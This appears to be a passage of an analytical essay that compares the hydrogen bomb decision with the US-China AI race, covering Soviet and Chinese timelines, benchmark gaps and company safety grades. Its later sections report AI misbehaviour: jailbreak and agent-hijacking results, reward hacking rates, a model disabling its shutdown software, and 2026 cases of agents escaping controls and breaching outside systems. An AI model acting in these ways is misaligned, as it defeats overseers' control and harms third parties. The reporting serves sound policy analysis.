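Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, tried to estimate this. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only about a hundred times the area. He thought that thirty atomic bombs would do as much damage to any realistic target as one Super, which would use the materials for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction. He also observed that the Soviet Union had far fewer important ports to attack by ship than the United States. He meant this as a reason to expect little from an American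 Super, but the larger number of American ports was also a reason to fear a Soviet one.

Senator Brien McMahon, the Super's strongest supporter in Congress, used similar arithmetic to reject the moral objection. He saw no ethical difference between one Super and 143 atomic bombs that could devastate the same thousand square miles. The comparison weakens his case for the Super, since it implies that a country with hundreds of atomic bombs would have less to fear from lacking one.

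Truman asked three officials for advice. One of them, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, consulted Oppenheimer but could not see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three met Truman for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982, based on what an aide of Acheson's had told him. In his account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

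Truman announced the decision the same day. In March he secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein cite a poll in which 73% of Americans supported building it, though about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

### The tests that followed

Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until March 1951, more than a year after Truman's decision. The main tests came later:

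| Date | Country | Approximate power | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen explosion, from a device too heavy to be a practical weapon |
| Mid-November 1952 | United States | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb with no fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | Layered device, powered partly by fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | True hydrogen bomb, easily adapted for aircraft |
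| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | More than 1 megaton | First Soviet true hydrogen bomb, a two-stage device |

In a true hydrogen bomb, a fairly small atomic explosion sets off a fusion explosion that can be as large as the designer wants. The one the Soviets tested in 1953 was a different kind of device. It needed a large atomic explosion to burn a modest amount of fusion fuel, and designers could not scale it up in the same way. The Soviet device was somewhat less powerful than the atomic bomb the Americans had tested the previous November.

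Strauss counted the 1953 Soviet device as a hydrogen bomb, which puts the Soviets only nine months behind and makes the timing premise look nearly true. If only true hydrogen bombs count, the Soviets were three years behind the first American test and 20 months behind the first American test of a device that an aircraft could readily have carried.

The second count seems fairer, because the officials in 1949 were arguing about a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. But Strauss had a point, because the 1953 device could probably have become a usable weapon quickly, whereas the American device of 1952 weighed tens of tons.

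### How long the United States could have waited

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He gave his answer in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and later in a book, *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, so his argument doesn't depend on their goodwill.

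In York's alternative history, the United States improves its atomic bombs and tests the half-megaton one by November 1952. The Soviets test their layered device in August 1953, as they really did, and match the Americans in the power of a single bomb. American instruments show that fusion produced part of the explosion, and Washington starts a crash programme.

At the pace of the real programme, the first American hydrogen bomb test would then have come in April 1956. York thought it might have come as early as September 1955, because computers had improved, and theoretical work and boosted-bomb tests would have continued in the meantime.

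In the worst case he considered plausible, the Soviets test their bomb when they actually did. In the case he thought most probable, they take until 1957 or 1958, because there is no American explosion in 1952 to show them that a much better design exists.

| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American true hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
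| First Soviet true hydrogen bomb test | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American position | Three years ahead | Two months ahead to five months behind | Roughly one to three years ahead |

So the United States could have waited about three and a half years, until the Soviets tested a device, and still finished at about the same time as they did, or earlier. York thought a few months either way would have made no difference, because it usually takes several years to turn a successful prototype into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories.

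In both of York's cases, waiting would also have delayed the first true hydrogen bomb anywhere by about three years. By then Stalin was dead, and York considered Eisenhower and Khrushchev more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would have stopped the weapon at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk. In the book's preface, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York says that the United States had driven the technological arms race faster than its own security required.

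York's weakest assumption is that a crash programme begun in 1953 would have found the key idea as quickly as the real one did. Teller and Ulam found it about 13 months after Truman's decision, while finishing calculations for a test that the Americans had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. A programme begun in 1953 could have taken longer to find it. If it had taken 26 months, and everything else had gone at the real pace, the first American test would have come in about June 1957, a year and a half after the Soviet one.

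That period would have been uncomfortable, but the United States would probably not have been helpless. By 1955 it had thousands of nuclear weapons, compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union, and many more aircraft and bases for delivering them. The Soviets also needed the insight, and an American test may have helped them find it. In an article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggest that the test's fallout may have contained the essential clue, though this is disputed.

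Strauss later wrote that if Americans had waited for the Soviet test, there was "no reason to believe" that they would have had enough time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense" on technical grounds, but thought York had overlooked the politics. Bundy believed that a president who had renounced the bomb and then watched the Soviets apparently succeed would have suffered the heaviest political damage.

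Bundy is probably right about that, and it helps explain Truman's choice. But it doesn't show that the country would have been less safe, unless a frightened public had pushed the next president into something reckless.

### Whether the Soviets would have stopped

The United States and the Soviet Union both gave the hydrogen bomb high priority in late 1949 or early 1950, and both had already studied it for years. Bundy found no evidence of Soviet hesitation. Andrei Sakharov, who became one of the main Soviet designers, had been working on the bomb since 1948.

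In his memoirs, Sakharov judged that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from going ahead. He thought Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov designed weapons rather than advising Stalin on strategy, and he was writing decades later, so this is an informed opinion and not a record of what Stalin said. But it fits the other evidence. It also counts heavily against what the physicist Luis Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer saying over lunch during the October meeting, that if the United States did not build the bomb, the Soviets would not either.

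York had already assumed that the Soviets would carry on, so Sakharov's judgement does not refute him, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. It does refute the hope that the Soviets would hold back if the United States did. It is less useful as a guide to what could have happened after Stalin died in March 1953.

Nobody offered Stalin the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, and it is harder to know how he would have answered it. He might have suspected a trick there too, but under a mutual ban on tests he would have relied on detecting American explosions rather than on American promises.

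### The attempt to stop the first test

A few of the same people tried again in 1952. Acheson had appointed a panel on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, among those at the panel's meeting on 6 May. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he was not a neutral historian of this episode.

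The panel wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, due that autumn, and seek an agreement with the Soviets that neither side would ever conduct one. Its members reasoned that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and that an agreement was more likely before either side had succeeded. Bush took the case privately to Acheson, who would not try to change the plan.

The test went ahead three days before the presidential election. Accounts differ on whether Truman wanted a short delay. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone the test until after the election, to keep it out of the campaign, and gave up when advisers said that waiting would be too wasteful. Bundy writes that Truman disliked the suggestion because it would let politics affect national security. In either case, nobody asked him to delay the test for the sake of a ban.

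Bundy thought that a ban on thermonuclear tests was the great missed option in both 1949 and 1952. It would have left both sides free to do theoretical work, and it would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil because a test explosion could be detected from abroad. By contrast, the Soviets could secretly violate the later treaty on biological weapons for years because producing those weapons causes no explosion.

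York's estimates also suggest that if the Soviets had signed a ban in 1950 and broken it in August 1953, the United States would have been roughly where it is in his worst plausible case, a few months ahead of the Soviets or behind them. If a government could accept that outcome, even a modest chance of success would have justified offering the ban.

There were reasons not to try. The Soviets had already rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer himself warned in 1949 that a less strict proposal would cause too much dissent in Washington to be ready in time. A ban would also have let the Soviets prepare a bomb in secret up to the point of testing it. Bundy claimed only that the Americans should have examined the idea, not that Stalin would have agreed to it.

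### Which premises held

The commitment premise was true. Truman had asked only whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but they were also determined to build one. The committee's majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but the Soviets had one in six years.

The timing premise was false for the weapon people were arguing about. The Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans, and there is no good reason to think they would have been faster if the Americans had abstained. An observer in August 1953 could easily have believed the premise was true, because the layered device made the Soviets seem to have caught up.

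Getting the hydrogen bomb second would probably have done the United States less harm than Strauss and the Chiefs claimed. They feared a period in which only the Soviets had the weapon. On York's assumptions that period would have lasted a few months at most, and on less favourable ones perhaps a year and a half. The United States would have had a much larger atomic arsenal throughout. Comparing test dates cannot settle whether Stalin's successors would have tried blackmail anyway, or whether American leaders would have held firm.

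As for the no-agreement premise, Truman's officials assumed it was true without making an offer that could have tested it.

Historians still disagree about the decision. York thought the committee had been right. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, and blamed the officials and advisers who had not shown him a third. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and the pressure from Congress. Historians also disagree about how much the American test of 1952 helped the Soviets. If the Soviets would have found the two-stage design by themselves in 1955, the United States would have lost its whole lead by waiting, but if they needed the American example, it could have waited until 1953 and still been first.

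## Whether China is racing and how far behind it is

Before approving the hydrogen bomb, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it. Americans who use the rival argument about AI nearly always mean China, and few people doubt that Chinese companies can build advanced models. It is much less certain whether the Chinese government wants AGI, or how long a Chinese company would need to reach it. One published estimate puts the present gap at 3%, and another puts it at nine months.

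### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a US House committee in April. He pointed to a 2017 national AI plan and the more recent AI Plus initiative to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Robots are another priority in the latest five-year plan and for a $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chan added that China's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for defence and attack.

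Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing. They cite its public statements and actions, and the absence of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that people associated with the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge but also benefit from alarm, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

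Public behaviour is limited evidence, though. The Soviet Union kept its germ-weapons programme largely hidden for 17 years. A secret Chinese AGI project would need many scarce advanced chips, which might make it easier to notice than a germ-weapons laboratory.

The best evidence that China's government is racing is its drive to make its own chips. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. But China would also need chips to put AI in every factory, so the programme doesn't show that it has decided to race for AGI, though it would make racing easier later. Allied intelligence had similar trouble telling German reactor research from work on a bomb. Chan thinks American controls gave the programme its urgency, so part of what looks like racing is a reaction to American policy.

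People who believe that China is racing can also cite the US commission that recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. The commission studies China, so its alarm is some evidence of a race, but its recommendation is direct evidence only of what some Americans want.

### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, though he thinks the industry overall cares more about efficiency, adoption and robots. Talk of AGI also helps a company attract investors and researchers, so spending is better evidence of its ambitions. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

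China's effort would survive the failure of any one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. They may not all be able to afford to compete for long. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030 (The Straits Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*).

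Company ambitions are enough to make the commitment premise true if "the technology" means steadily more capable models, because several Chinese companies are building them whatever the government thinks of AGI. If it means AGI that a state could use to dominate others, the government's intentions matter too, because it could take over the companies' work or stop it, as it stopped He Jiankui's gene editing. So p is close to 1 for better models, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership has good evidence that it is close to 1 for a state drive to dominate through AGI.

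### How researchers measure the gap

The most detailed public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

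CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It chooses the values that best fit the actual results. For V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

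CAISI (2025) gave no figure in months for an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reported only that it trailed even older American models on multi-step cyber and software tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, also compares the Chinese model with older American ones. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched a model from December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. The release dates imply gaps of about six and four months.

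Some of the two months that China appears to have gained between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 may come from a change of tests. The July assessment had no tests of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. On the eight tests for which CAISI gave scores for both models, GLM-5.2 was ahead on six, mostly by only one or two points.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, caused more excitement when it came out in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see) on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, British and American government institutes published a joint test of its cyber abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American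 models. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 browser flaws, whereas the best American models did so on about 20. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different skills.

Other estimates use different comparisons. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to compare Chinese and American models. It separately compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made the same comparison, but only on cyber tasks. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, which cites the Financial Times, UK AISI tested both single tasks, such as finding security flaws, and longer attacks that the models carried out on their own. NDTV reported the result without mentioning that it covered only cyber tasks, though The Decoder presented it alongside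 other cyber results.

Stanford University's annual AI Index estimates the gap from scores on a public leaderboard, according to Caixin Global (2026). Lea's October estimate for Bloomberg Intelligence comes from another public ranking, LiveBench. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, repeats both estimates and adds the opinion of Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, gives the longest recent estimate but names no source for it.

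| Source of estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Publicly released models in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models in four fields | About 6 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
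| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Top scores on a public leaderboard | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Top scores on LiveBench | 3%, down from 15% early in the year |
| Zhang Yaqin, October 2026 | His own judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | A projection with no named source | Up to 9 months |

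### How one gap can be both 3% and eight months

A percentage compares two scores on the same day, while a lag in months compares two dates on which models reached the same score. Suppose that a follower's new model is exactly as good as the leader's model from eight months ago, and that both companies take an easy test and a hard one:

| | Leader's model eight months ago | Leader's model today | Follower's model today |
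|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Hard test | 43% | 75% | 43% |

The follower is eight months behind on both tests, but it trails by three percentage points on the easy test and 32 on the hard one. Under CAISI's formula, a single difference in ability can produce both gaps, because the leader's odds of solving a task are about four times the follower's on each test. The gap is small on the easy test because scores there are so close to the maximum that further progress hardly affects them.

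The measured gap depends on the test. On a set of questions from a Stanford mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The Bloomberg figure comes from scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a difference of 2.3 points, or nearly 3% of the higher score. These scores are further from the maximum, so an easy test cannot fully explain the small gap. But Lea's percentage does not measure how long American models took to gain those 2.3 points. It also compares the leader with one unusually strong Chinese model, since only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

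Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65 on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That is a gap of 28%. The increase from 3% mostly reflects the different ranking, and Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method.

Small percentage gaps can also come from small choices in testing. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than the whole gap reported by Stanford or Bloomberg.

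### Why the estimates in months disagree

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind, not eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included two that were not public. Training a model on public test questions, or similar ones, can raise its score by more than its general ability. V4 Pro did badly on both non-public tests, which suggests this may have happened. But it also did badly on a public set of cyber problems, so it may be weaker at the kinds of task in these tests. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly judged in China Daily that Chinese models were comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

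Even when researchers agree on the scores, the lag in months depends on how they calculate it. Developers release models every few months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 100 in January and one scoring 112 in July, and the follower releases one scoring 104 in September. The follower is eight months behind the leader's lower-scoring January model, but two months behind its higher-scoring July model. If the leader improved steadily between those releases, it reached 104 in March, which makes the lag six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes these three methods and prefers the last, which fits smooth lines to the data.

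Epoch AI's figures give a real example. It finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points would take about seven months.

The measured gap also depends on the date, since it shrinks when a follower releases a model and grows when the leader does. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models.

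Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company first had a given ability. If the leader tests each finished model for four months before releasing it and the follower tests for only one, a six-month gap between releases is a nine-month gap between finished models. Some models are not generally released. CAISI's May estimate covered only publicly released models, but its July assessment included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 38% for Anthropic's publicly released Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies could also be holding models back, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

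The gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't exactly measure how far behind China is. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies also sell closed ones. If China's best model is closed, this gap makes China look further behind than it is.

The people who measure or report the gap may have an interest in its size. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also sets the rules on exporting chips to China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap in its May report with a roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI chose its tests early and published its method, which makes deliberate slanting harder. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has a more obvious interest in good news, though it did report weaknesses. American companies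 and officials who want fewer rules can also benefit from reports of a small gap. After Kimi K3's release, the White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

Together, the broad comparisons based on many tests suggest that publicly released Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind in mid-2026, and the percentages are consistent with that estimate. The gap was smaller on some skills and in some weeks.

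### What moved the gap in 2026

American controls on advanced chips have probably slowed Chinese AI in the short term. Chan says the controls made large-scale computing harder to get, though Chinese laboratories stayed close behind, probably by making their models more efficient, smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. Chinese chip factories also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they make their best chips with older equipment, which wastes more chips and costs more.

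But the controls have also encouraged China to replace American chips. Chinese designs made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held at least 90% of it before 2023. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia chips. Chan thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term. If they do, the same controls that help maintain the American lead today would shrink it later.

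In the autumn of 2026 the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia were left with spare capacity. Both reports are consistent with the rules having an effect, but companies delay models for many reasons, and the Z.ai report is second-hand and covers only one developer. Chinese chips may not make up for the lost access soon. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 25 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

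The nine-month estimate is a projection of what might happen if tighter defences against distillation slowed Chinese laboratories further. It starts from an estimate, attributed to Mozilla, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 and suggests that the gap has probably widened since.

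The evidence is mixed on whether the gap grew during 2026. CAISI's trend lines in May showed it widening, but UK AISI found in July that it had shrunk on cyber tasks, and Lea reported a record low in October. None of these measurements separates the effect of chip controls from the effects of distillation or faster American progress.

### What this means for the timing premise

The estimates in months are all calendar lags. They apply if American companies keep working, so they are closer to evidence about q than about p. How much an American halt would slow Chinese laboratories and the related question of catch-up time both concern the independence premise.

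The gap between today's models may also change before either country reaches AGI. Suppose the leader is 24 months from AGI and the follower is eight months behind, with 32 months of work left at the leader's pace. If the follower works at 80% of that pace, it will need 40 months and arrive 16 months after the leader. If it works 25% faster than the leader, it will arrive less than two months after. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, which makes the longer gap more likely. Better algorithms or plentiful Chinese chips would make the shorter one more likely.

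Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch's index since 2023, so the American lead has been much shorter than the three years it was with the hydrogen bomb. If Chinese laboratories could have made the same progress at the same pace without American work, American abstention would have delayed each new level of capability by only about half a year to a year. The timing premise would then be roughly true for the United States as a country, unless people would have used those months for safety research that also reached China.

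## Whether the rival's version would be worse

If Chinese companies would reach each new level of AI only months after American ones, the case for racing depends heavily on the comparison premise. Its supporters often treat it as obvious, but a rival's version could be "worse" in at least three ways:

- **Accident:** the rival is more likely to lose control of the technology or release it with a dangerous fault.
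- **Misuse:** the rival is more likely to harm people with it on purpose, for example in war or cyberattacks.
- **Bad political order:** the rival is more likely to use it to make an oppressive government permanent.

### Why the difference has to be large

Some of the harm may come from the technology itself, no matter who builds it. Rendall and colleagues put loss of control in this category, arguing that a superintelligence that escaped human control might dominate every state, including the one that built it.

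Suppose the rival is certain to build whatever we do, so that building reduces harm only if w < k × r. Suppose also that both builders are equally likely to lose control, but that we would do only a quarter as much harm as the rival through misuse and bad government:

| | If loss of control is the main danger | If misuse and bad government are the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from loss of control, either version | 80 | 20 |
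| Other harm from the rival's version | 20 | 80 |
| Other harm from our version | 5 | 20 |
| Our total as a share of the rival's | 85% | 40% |

Going first has to prevent more than 85% of the rival's harm in the first case and more than 40% in the second. Even if we never misused the technology, the figure in the first case would be 80%. Two people can agree about how the Chinese and American governments behave and still disagree about racing, because one worries mainly about losing control of AI and the other about who controls it.

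### Good aims and hasty methods

Which builder is worse can also depend on which of the three meanings is used. Suppose one builder has good aims but is in a hurry. It has a 30% chance of a disastrous accident and, if it avoids one, a 10% chance of creating a lasting tyranny. A second builder has worse aims but works slowly, and its corresponding chances are 10% and 40%.

If the accident counts as 100 units of harm and the tyranny as T, the expected harm is 30 + 0.07T from the hasty builder and 10 + 0.36T from the slow one. These are equal when T is about 69. Someone who thinks the tyranny would be half as bad as the accident should therefore prefer the slow builder (28 units of expected harm against 33.5), while someone who thinks they would be equally bad should prefer the hasty one (37 against 46).

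The hasty builder could remove the conflict by being more careful. With a 10% chance of an accident, its expected harm would be 10 + 0.09T, which is lower than the slow builder's for any positive T. But a builder that thinks it is in a race has a reason not to slow down, so the race can lead it to build a worse version.

### Tests of Chinese and American models

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The American models responded to 8%. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. CAISI's department had an interest in the result, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to announce that "American AI dominates", but slanted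 testing is unlikely to explain such a large gap in safeguards.

The newer GLM-5.2 did better. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly available agent-hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. It also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop software exploits when the request included no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work either.

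Part of the difference comes from how companies release their models. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, whereas the American models in its safeguard tests came with any extra filters that their developers run. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. Publishing the weights therefore makes misuse easier, but a Chinese company can stop publishing them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

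In one comparison that includes more American companies, knowing that a model is American does little to help predict how it will behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One set measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's best model did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from Nvidia. The rate was 51% for a model from xAI, Elon Musk's company, and 63% for one of Google's.

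### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. The overall score runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+):

| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
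|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

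The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap about half the size of the one between Anthropic and xAI. But the averages understate the American advantage in a race, because the three highest-scoring companies are also among the most likely to reach AGI first.

Companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. None scored above D+, and the panel judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". An American lead would therefore put AGI in the hands of companies with a poor plan for controlling it, instead of companies with almost no plan.

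The leading American companies have published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds and describe what the developer will do when a model reaches them, but none of the three Chinese companies has done so. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In some cases they did so because of what competitors might do, and a pledge that lapses when a rival is close offers little protection in a race.

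Chinese companies' low grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. The experts relied mainly on public information, and the institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found specific safety results for 31. Results for only nine of those were available by launch. The 3.6% is less informative than it looks, because SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison and did not count a main model's results towards other sizes and versions of the same model. SemiAnalysis also warned against using its numbers to rank companies by safety, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات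 سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

It is harder to dismiss SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Leading American developers have published safety reports for some of their main models. Some outside testing has begun in China. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that a Beijing group found a new DeepSeek model safer than earlier ones, though the new model still sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down.

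### What the two governments require

China regulates AI heavily, but its binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. According to SemiAnalysis, under these rules, high capability alone does not oblige a developer to assess a model's risks. In September 2026, a national standards committee published a safety framework warning that models might take resources without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, but the framework creates no binding requirements tied to capability. Companies can also register for safety assessments by a government-affiliated institute, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

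China was tightening its AI policy by late 2026. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. One analyst they quote thinks Beijing wants to protect a strategic asset. Foreign targets would be safer whatever the motive, though the Chinese government could keep the stronger tools for itself.

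The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring companies to tell the public about AI incidents, though states including California and New York have passed AI safety laws. The federal government can still act forcefully. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its release.

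People have sometimes imagined China as more careful than the United States. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games held between 2020 and 2024, in which players acted as governments and companies developing advanced AI. The games' three lead facilitators recalled that China was "generally more consistent and rational" about reducing risk, while elections disrupted American strategy. The facilitators also grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their memories of how players imagined China are weak evidence about the real country.

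### The failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

These were serious failures of care, because the companies knew their models had offensive abilities and did not contain the models. The Future of Life Institute's panel had given the same two companies its highest scores, using evidence collected up to 3 June, but their good written policies and extensive testing did not prevent the failures.

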